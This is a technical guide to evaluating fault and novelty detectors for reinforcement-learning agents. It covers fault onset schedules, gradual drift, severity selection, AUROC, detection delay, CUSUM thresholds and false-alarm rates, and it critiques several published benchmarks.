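With a fixed onset, every full-length run has the same number of altered steps, which makes delays easy to compare. But the fault always begins at about the same phase of the task, and a detector that works while the lander is descending might fail during touchdown. Random onsets cover all phases, but some runs end too soon for the fault to be detected. DEXTER scores windows of ten steps, so if the fault begins five steps before the end, no window contains only altered readings. With CUSUM added, DEXTER took 23 steps on average to detect that light noise on CartPole's sensors had become correlated from one step to the next. In a 200-step episode, about one in ten random onsets leaves fewer than 23 steps.

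A reasonable compromise is to draw the onset at random from the middle part of the episode, for example between steps 125 and 250 of 500, and to use the same draws for every detector.

### Changes between episodes

Some testers introduce the change at a reset. In *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026), an agent runs for 50 episodes of 1,000 steps, and a fault such as 10% stronger gravity begins at episode 15. The earlier episodes of the same run supply the normal values for setting the thresholds. Each statistic covers a window of 300 steps that moves forward 50 steps at a time, so neighbouring windows share 250 steps. The clean part of the run contains only about 50 windows that don't overlap, which is few for setting a threshold that clean data should rarely cross.

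Starting a perturbation at a reset removes the jump in the readings that reveals many sensor faults. For example, if a ten-step delay is present from the first step of an episode, the lander never appears to leap back. A detector that clears its running sum at every reset also has to collect evidence again in each episode.

The Real-World RL suite, described in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, changes physical constants only between episodes. The user chooses a constant, its limits, the size of the random steps and the number of episodes between updates, then picks one of these schedules:

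| Schedule | What happens at each update | Where sudden changes occur |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | The value stays at its starting setting | At the first altered episode only |
| Random walk | The value moves up or down at random | Rarely |
| Drift | The value moves one way and stops at the limit | Rarely |
| Cyclic | The value moves one way, then returns to the opposite limit | At each return |
| Uniform | The suite draws a new value from the whole range | At most updates |
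| Saw wave | The value climbs to the maximum, then falls to the minimum | Rarely |

A random walk can go up or down, and the drift and cyclic schedules each have a rising and a falling version. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues compare the cyclic schedule to equipment that wears out until someone repairs it. Their settings don't quite match this comparison, because in the hardest CartPole setting the pole's length climbs to 3.0 and then returns to 0.3, far below its normal length of 1.0. A tester can imitate wear and repair by setting the lower limit to the normal value.

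The suite's difficulty levels also need checking. Humanoid's normal joint damping is 0.1, but the easiest level varies it between 0.6 and 0.8. This narrow range may help an agent that learns within it, but an agent trained at 0.1 faces at least a sixfold increase from the start.

Other recent tools change the constants during an episode. *Dynamic Context Scheduling* (2026) offers one-way drift, random walks and large jumps at random steps. *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) uses NS-Gym, a library for scheduling changes to an environment, to make small changes at random steps that carry over into later episodes. In its version of LunarLander, about eight changes occur in a million steps, and the published result files record the exact step of each, which a tester needs to label the data. In both papers, agents are trained under the changing conditions, which a novelty test must avoid.

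### Sudden, periodic and intermittent changes

To compare sudden with gradual changes, the tester should keep their size the same. *Tracking Drift* (2026) comes close to this with simulated robots. Its sudden version multiplies the body mass by a random factor between 0.7 and 1.3. The linear version moves the factor steadily from 0.7 to 1.3, and the periodic version moves it back and forth between the same limits.

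These runs are hard to label because the mass is normal or nearly normal at some steps, which shouldn't count as anomalous. The factor passes through 1.0, where the mass is normal, halfway through the linear version and twice per cycle in the periodic version. The sudden version can also draw a factor very close to 1.0. A ramp that starts at the normal value and moves away from it avoids most of this problem.

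*RobustRLlib* (2026) also has an explicit setting for whether a random disturbance is redrawn at every step, held for an episode or fixed. The same random offset can therefore produce noise or a constant error. Redrawing it makes the reading jump at every step, which a one-step prediction detector can pick up, but holding it leaves the changes between steps correct, so a detector has to detect that the level itself is wrong.

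Intermittent faults stop and recur. A frozen sensor usually causes a jump when it starts working again, so a detector that reacts to jumps can catch the fault then, even if it missed the start. A running sum, however, may shrink back toward zero between faults.

In the Real-World RL suite, the probability and duration of a stuck sensor together determine how intermittent the fault is. The shares below assume eight independent readings, each of which can get stuck again only after it has recovered.

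| Probability per step | Steps stuck | Share of time one given reading is stuck | Share of steps with at least one reading stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5 | 5% | 33% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 34% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 50 | 72% | over 99% |

The last two settings are intermittent for each sensor but almost continuous for the agent.

Even a record of when the fault was active isn't enough to label every step. *RobustRLlib* can push a robot's body at set intervals, with a chosen force and duration. A five-step push might make the robot stumble for another twenty steps. The robot is still moving abnormally then, even though the physics is back to normal, so an alarm is hardly a mistake. The tester could label these steps separately and leave them out of the false alarm rate.

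### Why a ramp is unfair to detectors

The gradual-drift fault in OOD-RL-Bench scales the dynamics by a factor that increases linearly over 200 steps. At severity 0.8, the factor rises from 1 to 2.2, or by 0.006 per step.

| Steps after onset | Factor after a sudden change | Factor on the ramp |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.20 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 2.20 | 1.06 |
| 50 | 2.20 | 1.30 |
| 100 | 2.20 | 1.60 |
| 200 or more | 2.20 | 2.20 |

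Suppose a detector recognises the change perfectly once the factor reaches 1.3 but can't distinguish it from normal behaviour below that. It can't detect the fault in the first 50 steps, although the tester labels them all anomalous. With 334 altered steps in total, its AUROC can be at most 0.925 and its delay is at least 50 steps, compared with 1.0 and zero for the sudden change.

One remedy is to leave the early part of the ramp out of the AUROC and start scoring at a factor fixed in advance, such as the smallest one that measurably changes the agent's flight or reward when applied suddenly. Choosing this factor after seeing the detectors' scores would let the tester favour one detector.

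A report of detection delay is more useful if it includes how large the fault had become when the alarm went off. In OOD-RL-Bench, the window-statistics detector was the fastest on gradual drift, taking 81 steps on average. At severity 0.8, that would correspond to a factor of about 1.49. An engineer can compare this factor with what the machine can tolerate, and unlike the number of steps, it doesn't automatically double when the tester makes the ramp half as steep.

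Testing several ramp lengths is also worthwhile, because some detectors adapt to slow changes. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a robot that compares its latest prediction errors with their recent average and registers a change when an error is more than three standard deviations away. If the error grows linearly, the average and standard deviation grow with it. Once the whole comparison window lies on the ramp, the newest error is only about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, however steep the ramp is. The detector therefore has to catch the ramp near its start, when ordinary noise can hide a slow rise. A threshold fixed on clean data doesn't have this weakness.

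### CUSUM on gradual drift

PEDM ranked first on gradual drift in the July study, with an AUROC of 0.869, although Mittag and colleagues had expected this fault to suit CUSUM. The November study repeated the comparison and lengthened the ramp to 400 steps in Breakout, where episodes are twice as long.

| Environment | Change | PEDM | Window statistics | DEXTER | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | Sudden | 0.790 | 0.723 | 0.737 | 0.490 |
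| | Gradual | 0.729 | 0.657 | 0.679 | 0.501 |
| Acrobot | Sudden | 0.948 | 0.621 | 0.766 | 0.414 |
| | Gradual | 0.894 | 0.584 | 0.707 | 0.428 |
| Breakout | Sudden | 0.727 | 0.917 | 0.874 | 0.629 |
| | Gradual | 0.667 | 0.847 | 0.801 | 0.610 |

Averaged over five strengths, PEDM, window statistics and DEXTER each scored 0.04 to 0.07 lower when the change was gradual. CUSUM's average barely changed, but it was close to or below chance in LunarLander and Acrobot either way.

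The likely reason is that Mittag and colleagues' CUSUM adds up the distance of each state reading from its normal average. A lander with altered dynamics moves too far at each step, but its height and tilt needn't stay on one side of their averages. Adding up prediction errors would test the original expectation better, since those errors should stay high for as long as the fault lasts. The November study came closest to this by applying CUSUM to DEXTER's scores, but the combination did slightly worse on gradual drift than DEXTER alone in all three environments.

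### How far ahead to predict

Longer prediction horizons made sudden shutdown harder for Danesh and Fern's recurrent network to detect, but they helped it detect a slowly drifting sensor. For the drifting sensor, predicting 10 or 20 steps ahead instead of one clearly improved the AUROC.

If a sensor's error grows by 0.01 per step, a one-step prediction is off by only 0.01, because it starts from a reading that already contains almost all of the error. A prediction made 20 steps earlier is off by 0.20. The longer prediction is also less accurate on clean data, so it helps only if the drift adds more to the prediction error than the model's own error does. With a shutdown, the one-step error is already large at the onset, and a longer horizon mainly adds model error. On the physics faults, the horizon made little difference, though one-step predictions did slightly better.

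Danesh and Fern write that a horizon of 20 steps means a delay of at least 20 steps. This doesn't follow from their formula, which compares the observation at step 80, for example, with a prediction made at step 60, so a sensor that fails at step 80 could raise the score immediately. Their measured delays did grow by roughly the length of the horizon, so perhaps their program assigns scores to different steps than the formula does. Anyone reusing the program should check this before comparing delays.

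The speed of their sensor drift is also unclear. They describe noise that grows with the time step and give a setting of 0.0001 for LunarLander. If the noise is this setting times the step number, it reaches only 0.05 by step 500. Yet the agent lost 39% of its reward under drift and only 13% under independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The errors may instead add up from step to step, which would make the drift far larger.

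The robot in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* averages its errors over all the steps it predicts instead of using a single horizon. A benchmark with both a slow drift and a sudden failure can test whether this averaging keeps the advantages of short and long horizons.

### Choosing the severity by its consequences

Danesh and Fern's rule of avoiding immediate crashes still allows perturbations of very different strengths. Changing gravity reduced the agent's reward by 19% in CartPole and 53% in LunarLander. A detector may therefore score lower in one environment only because the perturbation there was weaker.

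Nasvytis and colleagues set their noise levels so that agents retrained with uncorrelated noise lose about 1%, 25% and 50% of their reward. The levels therefore show how noisy the task already is before the switch to correlated noise, not how much harm the switch does.

This may be why a stronger level doesn't always make detection easier. When noise in Acrobot's sensors became correlated from one step to the next, DEXTER's AUROC rose from 0.74 at the light level to 0.99 at the strong one. But when the same kind of noise acted on Reacher's underlying state, DEXTER's AUROC was 0.56, 0.51 and 0.55 as the level increased.

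A 1% loss in reward is also hard to measure. Nasvytis and colleagues average over 50 episodes. If the standard deviation between episodes is 10% of the mean reward, the 50-episode mean has a standard error of 1.4%, which is larger than the loss.

### Sweeping the severity

A sweep tests the same fault at several strengths. OOD-RL-Bench reports a sweep of dynamics scaling for PEDM. The last column is the share of clean scores that would raise an alarm if the threshold were low enough to catch 95% of the altered steps.

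| Severity | Factor | AUROC | False alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56% |
| 0.4 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 40% |
| 0.6 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17% |

The sweep provides a way to estimate PEDM's score on the ramp. If each moment on the ramp is as easy to detect as a constant change of the same size, and the drift was also run at severity 0.8, averaging over the 200 steps of the ramp and the 134 steps at full strength gives an AUROC of about 0.84. The reported 0.869 is slightly higher. So PEDM probably scores lower on gradual drift than on the sudden change because the change is weak in the early steps, not because slow changes are especially hard to detect.

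Sweeps also show differences between detectors that a suite with only strong faults would mostly miss. At the weakest of the five levels in the November study, ACTI scored 0.923, PEDM 0.827 and DEXTER 0.780. At the highest levels, the gap shrank to between 0.01 and 0.02.

A severity number is hard to interpret without its formula, even within one team's work. At severity 0.5, the regime switch doubles the variance of the readings in the July description and quadruples it in the November one. The action-conditioned fault amplifies the lander's movement by a factor of 1.75 in the July description but reduces it to 0.6 of its normal size in the November one.

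### Choosing the severity before running a detector

A tester who has already seen the scores can pick strengths at which a favoured detector does well. To rule this out, Mittag and colleagues fixed the strengths for the November study before running any detector. They considered nine faults in six environments, or 54 pairs, and treated each pair as follows:

1. They ran one pilot policy from 20 starting seeds at a range of severities.
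2. They measured how much the fault changed the data, for example by the distance between the altered states and those of the matching clean run, or between commanded and executed actions.
3. They fitted a step-shaped curve that can only rise with severity, and used its flat sections as the distinct levels of effect that the fault can reach.
4. They chose five levels, at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the largest effect for that pair.

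They dropped a pair if its effect clearly fell as severity rose, if it had fewer than five distinct levels, or if high severities made the simulator unstable. For the action-conditioned fault, the triggering condition also had to be true in 20% to 80% of clean steps.

Of the 54 pairs, 39 qualified.

| Fault | Where it qualified | Why it failed elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, dropout, regime switch, stuck actuator | All six environments | – |
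| Shuffled readings | All except Acrobot | Too few levels |
| Delayed observations | LunarLander, Breakout | Effect fell as severity rose |
| Dynamics scaling | LunarLander, Acrobot, Breakout | Unstable simulation |
| Gradual drift | LunarLander, Acrobot, Breakout | Unstable simulation |
| Action-conditioned change | Acrobot, Breakout | Too few levels, or condition too rare or too common |

Mittag and colleagues originally required at least six faults. They lowered this to four after seeing which pairs qualified, but before running a detector.

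The main comparison uses only the four faults in the top row, so it contains no delay and no change to the physics. In the three robot tasks, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid, no delay or physics fault qualified. The excluded faults include the two that were hardest to detect in July. On LunarLander, PEDM averages 0.885 over the four faults in the main comparison, but only 0.790 on dynamics scaling, 0.733 on delay and 0.729 on gradual drift. A reader who sees only the main average would overestimate PEDM's performance on these last three faults.

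The exclusions have more to do with the method than with the faults. The measured effect of a delay can fall as the delay gets longer, probably because a running robot repeats its movements. If one stride takes 12 time steps, a reading six steps late shows the opposite leg position, while one ten steps late is nearly back in phase. The longer delay changes the recorded states less, although it would probably do more harm to an agent that had to act on it. Ordering the levels by delay length would keep this fault in the comparison.

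The physics faults failed because multiplying a robot's movements and writing the result back into the simulator made the simulation unstable. Changing the mass in the simulator's own equations might well work, since Haider and colleagues did this with HalfCheetah.

The procedure also isn't fully neutral, even though it runs no detector. It favours faults that push the states steadily further from the clean run, which is what many detectors measure. The correlated noise of Nasvytis and colleagues would probably fail it, because the noise stays the same size however strongly it is correlated.

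## Scoring detection delay and false alarms

AUROC measures whether altered steps tend to score higher than clean ones. Because an operator receives alarms rather than rankings, the tester also has to set a threshold and measure how soon the detector's score crosses it after a fault and how often it does so when there is no fault.

### One run scored in several ways

In this invented run of ten steps, the fault begins at step 6.

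| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Score | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Three common measures depend only on the order of the scores.

| Measure | How to compute it | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Pair every altered step with every clean step, and take the share of pairs in which the altered step scores higher (ties count half) | 22/25 = 0.88 |
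| AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) | Go through the steps from the highest score to the lowest. At each altered step, note the share of altered steps so far, then average these shares | (1 + 1 + 1 + 4/5 + 5/7)/5 = 0.90 |
| False-positive rate at 95% detection | Lower the threshold until it catches at least 95% of altered steps, and take the share of clean steps that reach it | 2/5 = 40% |

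A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5 and an AUPRC equal to the share of altered steps. In a 500-step run with 334 altered steps, chance AUPRC is 0.668, so a score of 0.70 is barely better than guessing. Mittag and colleagues compare equal numbers of altered and clean steps, which makes chance 0.5 for both measures.

A useless detector has a false-positive rate of about 95% at 95% detection. This measure has two drawbacks for judging alarms. Its threshold depends on the scores of the altered steps, which no operator has in advance. The detector must also catch nearly every altered step, when a single alarm is usually enough. In the invented run, the threshold must drop to 0.25 to catch step 6, which has a low score. A threshold of 0.65 would miss steps 6 and 7 but catch the fault at step 8 with no false alarms.

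The remaining measures need a fixed threshold:

| Threshold | Alarms at steps | Clean steps with an alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 of 5 | 1 step |
| 0.65 | 8, 9, 10 | 0 of 5 | 2 steps |
| 0.95 | None | 0 of 5 | No alarm |

The per-step false alarm rate, 20% in the first row, is the share of clean steps with an alarm. The per-episode rate is the share of clean episodes with at least one alarm. The delay is the number of steps from the onset to the first alarm at or after it, so an alarm at the onset has a delay of zero.

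### Early alarms and missing alarms

With a threshold of 0.45, the detector raises an alarm at step 4, two steps before the perturbation begins. OOD-RL-Bench measures delay to the first alarm after the onset, so it would ignore this alarm and record a delay of 1 for the alarm at step 7. But if the system stops at its first alarm, the run ends at step 4 and never reaches step 7. Subtracting the onset from the step of the first alarm gives −2, and averaging such values would let early alarms cancel out late ones. It is safer to count the run as a false alarm, exclude it from the average delay and report the number of such runs.

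Zollicoffer and colleagues instead test for false positives in separate runs of the unaltered environment. This gives a clean estimate of the false-positive rate, but the tester still has to decide how to treat early alarms in the faulty runs.

A run without an alarm has no detection delay, so testers assign it a substitute value. Mittag and colleagues use the number of steps left after the onset, which is 334. Nasvytis and colleagues use the maximum episode length, even though their onsets are random. In a 200-step episode with an onset at step 140, a missed fault therefore adds 200 steps to the total delay, although only 60 steps remained.

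Either substitute can make very different detectors look alike. Suppose detector A always raises its alarm 100 steps after onset, while detector B raises its alarm immediately in 70% of runs and never in the other 30%. Counting each miss as a delay of 334 steps gives both detectors an average delay of about 100 steps. Reporting the share of runs with an alarm separately from the delay in those runs would show the difference.

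### False alarms per step and per episode

A per-step false alarm rate of 10% may sound tolerable. If the alarms are independent, the chance of getting through a 200-step clean episode without one is 0.9²⁰⁰, less than one in a billion. The same calculation for other rates gives:

| False alarm rate per step | Clean episodes with a false alarm: 200 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |
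| 1% | 87% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 2.0% | 4.9% |
| 0.002% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

To keep false alarms to 1% of 500-step episodes, the per-step rate must be about 0.00002, or one false alarm in 50,000 steps.

In practice, false alarms cluster, because an unusual moment such as a hard landing raises several scores in a row. If they come in bursts of ten steps, a 10% per-step rate means an average of two bursts in 200 steps, and about 14% of episodes have none. In the extreme case, one episode in ten is all alarms and the others have none, so the per-episode rate is also 10%. The tester has to measure both rates because neither can be calculated from the other.

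If a detector raises no false alarms in 20 clean test episodes, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 299 clean episodes without a false alarm.

### Reading Danesh and Fern's delays

Danesh and Fern report the average delay together with the false alarm rate per clean step. On CartPole's sensor faults, their main recurrent network had a delay of 5.06 steps and a false alarm rate of 0.17.

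A program that ignored the data and raised alarms at random on 17% of steps would take an average of 5.9 steps (1/0.17) to raise its first alarm if the onset counts as step one, or 4.9 if it counts as step zero. The last column below repeats this calculation with the onset as step one. The calculation is not in Danesh and Fern's paper.

| Environment and faults | Detector | False alarm rate per step | Reported delay | Delay of random alarms |
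|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, sensor | Recurrent network | 0.17 | 5.06 | 5.9 |
| CartPole, sensor | Random forest | 0.19 | 7.59 | 5.3 |
| CartPole, physics | Recurrent network | 0.16 | 3.56 | 6.3 |
| CartPole, physics | Random forest | 0.20 | 8.92 | 5.0 |
| Acrobot, sensor | Recurrent network | 0.09 | 3.38 | 11.1 |
| LunarLander, sensor | Recurrent network | 0.07 | 5.08 | 14.3 |

The recurrent network took about five steps to detect the perturbation in both CartPole and LunarLander, but only the LunarLander result is clearly better than random alarms. The random forest was slower than random alarms in CartPole.

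This comparison is harsh on the detectors because it assumes alarms are independent. If the 17% came in bursts of ten steps, a random program would wait about 40 steps, and 5.06 steps would be a good result. The network's AUROC of 0.98 on these faults also shows that its scores responded to them. A fairer check would measure the wait for an alarm from the same step in matching clean runs, which preserves the clustering.

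Danesh and Fern mention only one alarm threshold for all seven environments. Their score adds up prediction errors over 4 to 28 readings, so the same threshold can be easier to exceed in some environments than in others. The false alarm rates do vary, from 0.07 to 0.20, and a threshold that is easier to exceed also shortens the delay. We therefore can't tell from the delays which environments make faults easier to detect. Danesh and Fern consider false alarm rates of around 10% too high for practical use and call for improvement by orders of magnitude.

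### Thresholds from clean scores

The simplest rule sets the threshold at a high percentile of clean scores. The 95th percentile gives a per-step false alarm rate of about 5%, or 25 to 50 steps with false alarms in each clean episode of the November study. A rate of one in 50,000 would require the 99.998th percentile, which takes hundreds of thousands of clean steps to estimate reliably.

Another rule sets the threshold at the highest score in a held-out set of clean episodes. If that set contains m episodes, a new clean episode has a 1 in m + 1 chance of exceeding all of them, even if alarms cluster. Twenty episodes therefore give a per-episode false alarm rate of 4.8%, and 99 give 1%. But a single extreme score determines the threshold. For example, a fault might triple a lander's usual prediction error, but one hard touchdown in the held-out runs might have produced an error 40 times the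 usual size. The detector would then never raise an alarm, even though it ranked almost all altered steps above almost all clean ones.

In OOD-RL-Bench, PEDM ranked first of eight detectors by average AUROC, at 0.874, but last by delay, at 271.9 of a possible 334 steps. Even on the fault it detected soonest, it took 115 steps on average. Mittag and colleagues attribute the delay to PEDM's threshold, which was the highest score on held-out clean data, whereas most of the other detectors used a high percentile. PEDM's scores under a fault often exceeded the clean scores from the same steps but stayed below the threshold until late in the episode.

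| Fault | PEDM: AUROC | PEDM: delay | Fastest detector | Its AUROC | Its delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics scaling | 0.927 | 297.3 | Window statistics | 0.899 | 26.9 |
| Gradual drift | 0.869 | 326.1 | Window statistics | 0.799 | 81.3 |
| Delayed observations | 0.697 | 322.8 | Window statistics | 0.533 | 72.6 |
| Main-engine fault | 0.636 | 334.0 | CUSUM | 0.470 | 145.9 |

On dynamics scaling, the window-statistics detector is clearly the better alarm if its false alarm rate is acceptable. But in the last two rows, the fastest detector scored close to or below chance, so its early alarms were probably false alarms that happened to come after the onset. Mittag and colleagues' table of delays omits the false alarm rates at the same thresholds, so a reader can't tell how much of any detector's speed comes from a lenient threshold.

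In the November study, Mittag and colleagues gave PEDM a 95th-percentile threshold, and its average delay was 12.5 steps. The environments and faults were different, so the threshold may not explain the whole change. A detector that raised alarms at random on 5% of steps would have an average delay of 19 steps, and ten of the 15 detectors took longer than that on average. Misses probably explain much of this, since each one adds several hundred steps to the total.

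Thresholds can also vary with time. If clean scores normally rise toward the end of an episode, a fixed threshold that is high enough for the end is too high for the beginning. Correcting ACTI's scores for their normal level at each step shortened its detection delay by 16 steps but raised AUROC by only 0.009. Extending ACTI's averaging window from 1 to 20 steps raised AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 at middle severity but lengthened the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

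### Running sums as an alarm rule

At each step, CUSUM computes

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + A(t) − Ā − k)

and raises an alarm when S(t) exceeds a threshold. A(t) is the current score, Ā the average clean score, and k a small allowance called the slack, which makes the sum shrink during normal operation. The sum can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay the response to a later fault.

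In the invented run, with an average of 0.27 and a slack of 0.10, the outlier at step 4 raises the sum to only 0.23, and the sum returns to zero by step 6. It then rises to 0.13 at step 7 and 0.66 at step 8, so a threshold of 0.5 detects the fault after two steps without a false alarm.

Nasvytis and colleagues set this threshold for DEXTER+C by recording the highest sum in each held-out clean episode and choosing the value that 1% of these maxima exceed. This controls the per-episode false-alarm rate directly and accounts for clustering. They apply the same rule to PEDM, so both detectors have the same target rate, unlike those in OOD-RL-Bench.

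However, the pseudocode in their paper is inconsistent. During use, it resets the sum to zero whenever it would become negative, but during calibration it lets the sum go negative. The example below shows both versions on the same clean scores.

| Step | Score minus average | Sum in calibration | Sum in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | +1 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | +2 | 0 | 3 |

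The maximum recorded for this episode in calibration is 0, but in use the sum reaches 3. The sum in use is never lower than the sum in calibration, so the threshold is too low and false alarms exceed the 1% target. If clean scores are independent and have no trend, the actual rate is about 2% of episodes, based on the standard formulas for random walks.

The error could be much larger if clean scores rise during an episode. The calibration sum would then sink at first and climb back to about zero, while the sum used for detection would stay near zero at first and then climb well above it, so most clean episodes could set off an alarm. The released program may not have this problem. Nasvytis and colleagues' results tables give detection times but no false alarm rates from further clean episodes, so they don't show whether the 1% target held.

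The pseudocode also has no slack term. Without one, a correctly calibrated 1% threshold for independent scores in a 200-step episode is nearly 40 standard deviations of the score. A fault that raises the score by one standard deviation would take about 40 steps to raise the sum from zero to the threshold. With a slack of half a standard deviation, the threshold falls to about 8 standard deviations and the delay to about 16 steps. These rough estimates, based on standard CUSUM approximations, suggest that adding slack would help DEXTER+C detect faults sooner.

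A high AUROC did not guarantee an alarm under this rule either. On Reacher with a severe external force, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.98, but its average detection time with CUSUM was 200.8 steps, so it almost never raised an alarm. Nasvytis and colleagues' AUROC can also be high when scores fall, but that is unlikely to explain this result, since PEDM's ordinary AUROC on severe Reacher perturbations averaged 0.90 in Haider and colleagues' tests.

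The choice between per-step and per-episode thresholds can reverse the apparent effect of CUSUM. In the November study, detection delay averaged 46.4 steps for DEXTER and 131.8 for DEXTER+C. But Mittag and colleagues allowed DEXTER alarms on 5% of clean steps, while they set DEXTER+C's threshold at the 95th percentile of whole-episode maxima. DEXTER+C therefore had a far stricter false-alarm limit, and the comparison doesn't show that CUSUM is slow.

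DEXTER+C's false alarm rate is also hard to interpret. With 20 calibration episodes, the 95th percentile of the episode maxima is close to the second-highest maximum, which a new clean episode exceeds about 9% of the time. DEXTER+C's alarm was on for 4.2% of clean steps, so either it stayed on for nearly half of each affected episode, or it was triggered in more than 9% of episodes. Publishing the per-episode rate would show which is true.

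### Novelty that starts between episodes

When a change begins at a reset, testers can score whole episodes instead of steps. DARPA's *SAIL-ON*, a US military research programme on AI systems that face changing conditions, tests agents in trials, each of which is a series of normal episodes followed by novel ones.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes the programme's Monopoly test, in which a trial has 100 games. The evaluators introduce a novelty in one game and keep it for the rest. The paper's agent scored between 32% and 90% on detection, depending on the novelty's type and difficulty.

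*Weibull-Open-World (WOW) Multi-Type Novelty Detection in CartPole3D* (Boult, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) describes a three-dimensional CartPole test with balls moving around the cart. For each episode, which normally lasts 200 steps, the agent reports the probability that the world has changed. A separate team runs the tests and keeps the novelties secret so the agent's designers cannot tune their detector to them.

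DARPA SAIL-ON's *Program Metrics* and Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, define similar measures under different names:

| SAIL-ON | Pinto and colleagues | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | CDT (correctly detected trials) | Share of trials with an alarm in a novel episode and, for CDT, none in a normal one |
| M2.1 | WDT (wrongly detected trials) | Share of trials with an alarm in a normal episode |
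| M1 | IDN (instances to detect novelty) | Novel episodes missed, averaged over correctly detected trials only |

SAIL-ON's formula for M2 doesn't make clear whether an earlier false alarm disqualifies a trial. M1 counts every missed novel episode, while IDN counts only those before the first correct alarm. The two counts are equal if the agent never withdraws an alarm.

Suppose each trial has 100 games and the novelty starts in game 41:

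| Trial | First alarm | Outcome | Novel games missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Game 43 | Correct | 2 |
| B | Game 12 | False alarm | – |
| C | None | Missed | – |
| D | Game 41 | Correct | 0 |

CDT is 50%, WDT is 25% and IDN is 1. *NovPhy* (2023), a testbed for physical reasoning, counts the game in which the alarm comes as part of the delay, so its delay for the same results would be 2.

Pinto and colleagues argue that accuracy and similar measures are misleading here. If a trial has 10 normal and 90 novel episodes, an agent that always reports novelty is 90% accurate without detecting the change. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on normal and novel episodes, is still 50%, but its CDT score is zero. Under CDT, one alarm before the change fails the whole trial, and further false alarms don't affect the score.

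The formulas for their measures don't depend on the number of normal episodes, as they also say, but the results do. If an agent has a 1% chance of a false alarm in each normal game, it fails 10% of trials with 10 normal games and 33% of trials with 40. IDN needs similar care, because an agent that detects only the most obvious 10% of novelties can have an IDN of zero. In CartPole3D, an IDN of zero can also mean that the agent spent 200 steps in the changed world before reporting the novelty.

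*Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), which tests failure detectors for robots, also counts whole runs, but it labels them by whether the robot fails. A warning in a successful run is a false positive. The detection time is the step of the first warning in a failed run. Because there is no onset to measure from, an accidental warning at step 3 looks like a very fast detection, so the detection time is informative only alongside the false positive rate.

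### What to report

For an alarm to be comparable with others, a tester should publish at least the following for each detector and fault:

- AUROC and AUPRC, with the share of altered steps.
- The threshold rule, and the number of clean episodes used to set it.
- The false alarm rate on further clean episodes, both per step and per episode, with the episode length.
- The shares of faulty runs with an alarm before the onset, with a first alarm after it, and with no alarm at all.
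- The median delay in the runs with a first alarm after the onset, and how the tester counted the onset step.
- The delay measured from the same step in clean runs.

To compare detectors, the tester should set their thresholds so that they all have the same per-episode false alarm rate. A plot of detection delay against false alarm rate, called an activity monitoring operating characteristic curve, shows whether the detectors' ranking changes when the operator can tolerate more or fewer false alarms.

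## Checking that the score measures the injected change

A detector's score can rise during an episode in which nothing goes wrong. In LunarLander, a network that predicts the next state will probably make larger errors when the craft's legs hit the ground than during its smooth descent. If a tester injects a fault at step 166 and the lander touches down at step 250, the impact falls among the steps labelled anomalous. The detector gets credit for its large errors there, although it would have made them without the fault. Mittag and colleagues call this "score drift".

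In the invented run below, the fault begins at step 5. Fault A has no effect on the detector's score, and fault B raises it by 0.02.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean run | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Fault A | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Fault B | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.33 |

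The result depends on what the tester compares the altered steps with:

| Comparison | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, steps 5–8 against steps 1–4 of the same run | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AUROC, steps 5–8 against steps 5–8 of the clean run | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Share of steps 5–8 that score higher than the same step of the clean run (ties count half) | 50% | 100% |

The comparison within one run gives a perfect score even for fault A, which the detector did not notice at all.

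### The matched-time comparison

To remove the effect of drift, Mittag and colleagues compare the faulty run with a clean run at the same steps:

1. Fit the detector on separate clean runs.
2. Run the frozen policy from a chosen seed without the fault.
3. Produce the matching faulty run, post hoc or online.
4. Score both runs from the first step, so that detectors with a memory start in the same condition.
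5. Drop the scores from before the onset in both runs.
6. Compute the AUROC, with the faulty run's remaining scores as the anomalous class and the clean run's as the normal class.
7. Repeat for the other seeds and average.

In a 500-step run with an onset at step 166, each class has one score from each of the same 334 steps. If one of the runs ends early, the tester should keep only the steps that both runs reached. Otherwise the late steps would appear in only one class, and drift could affect the result again.

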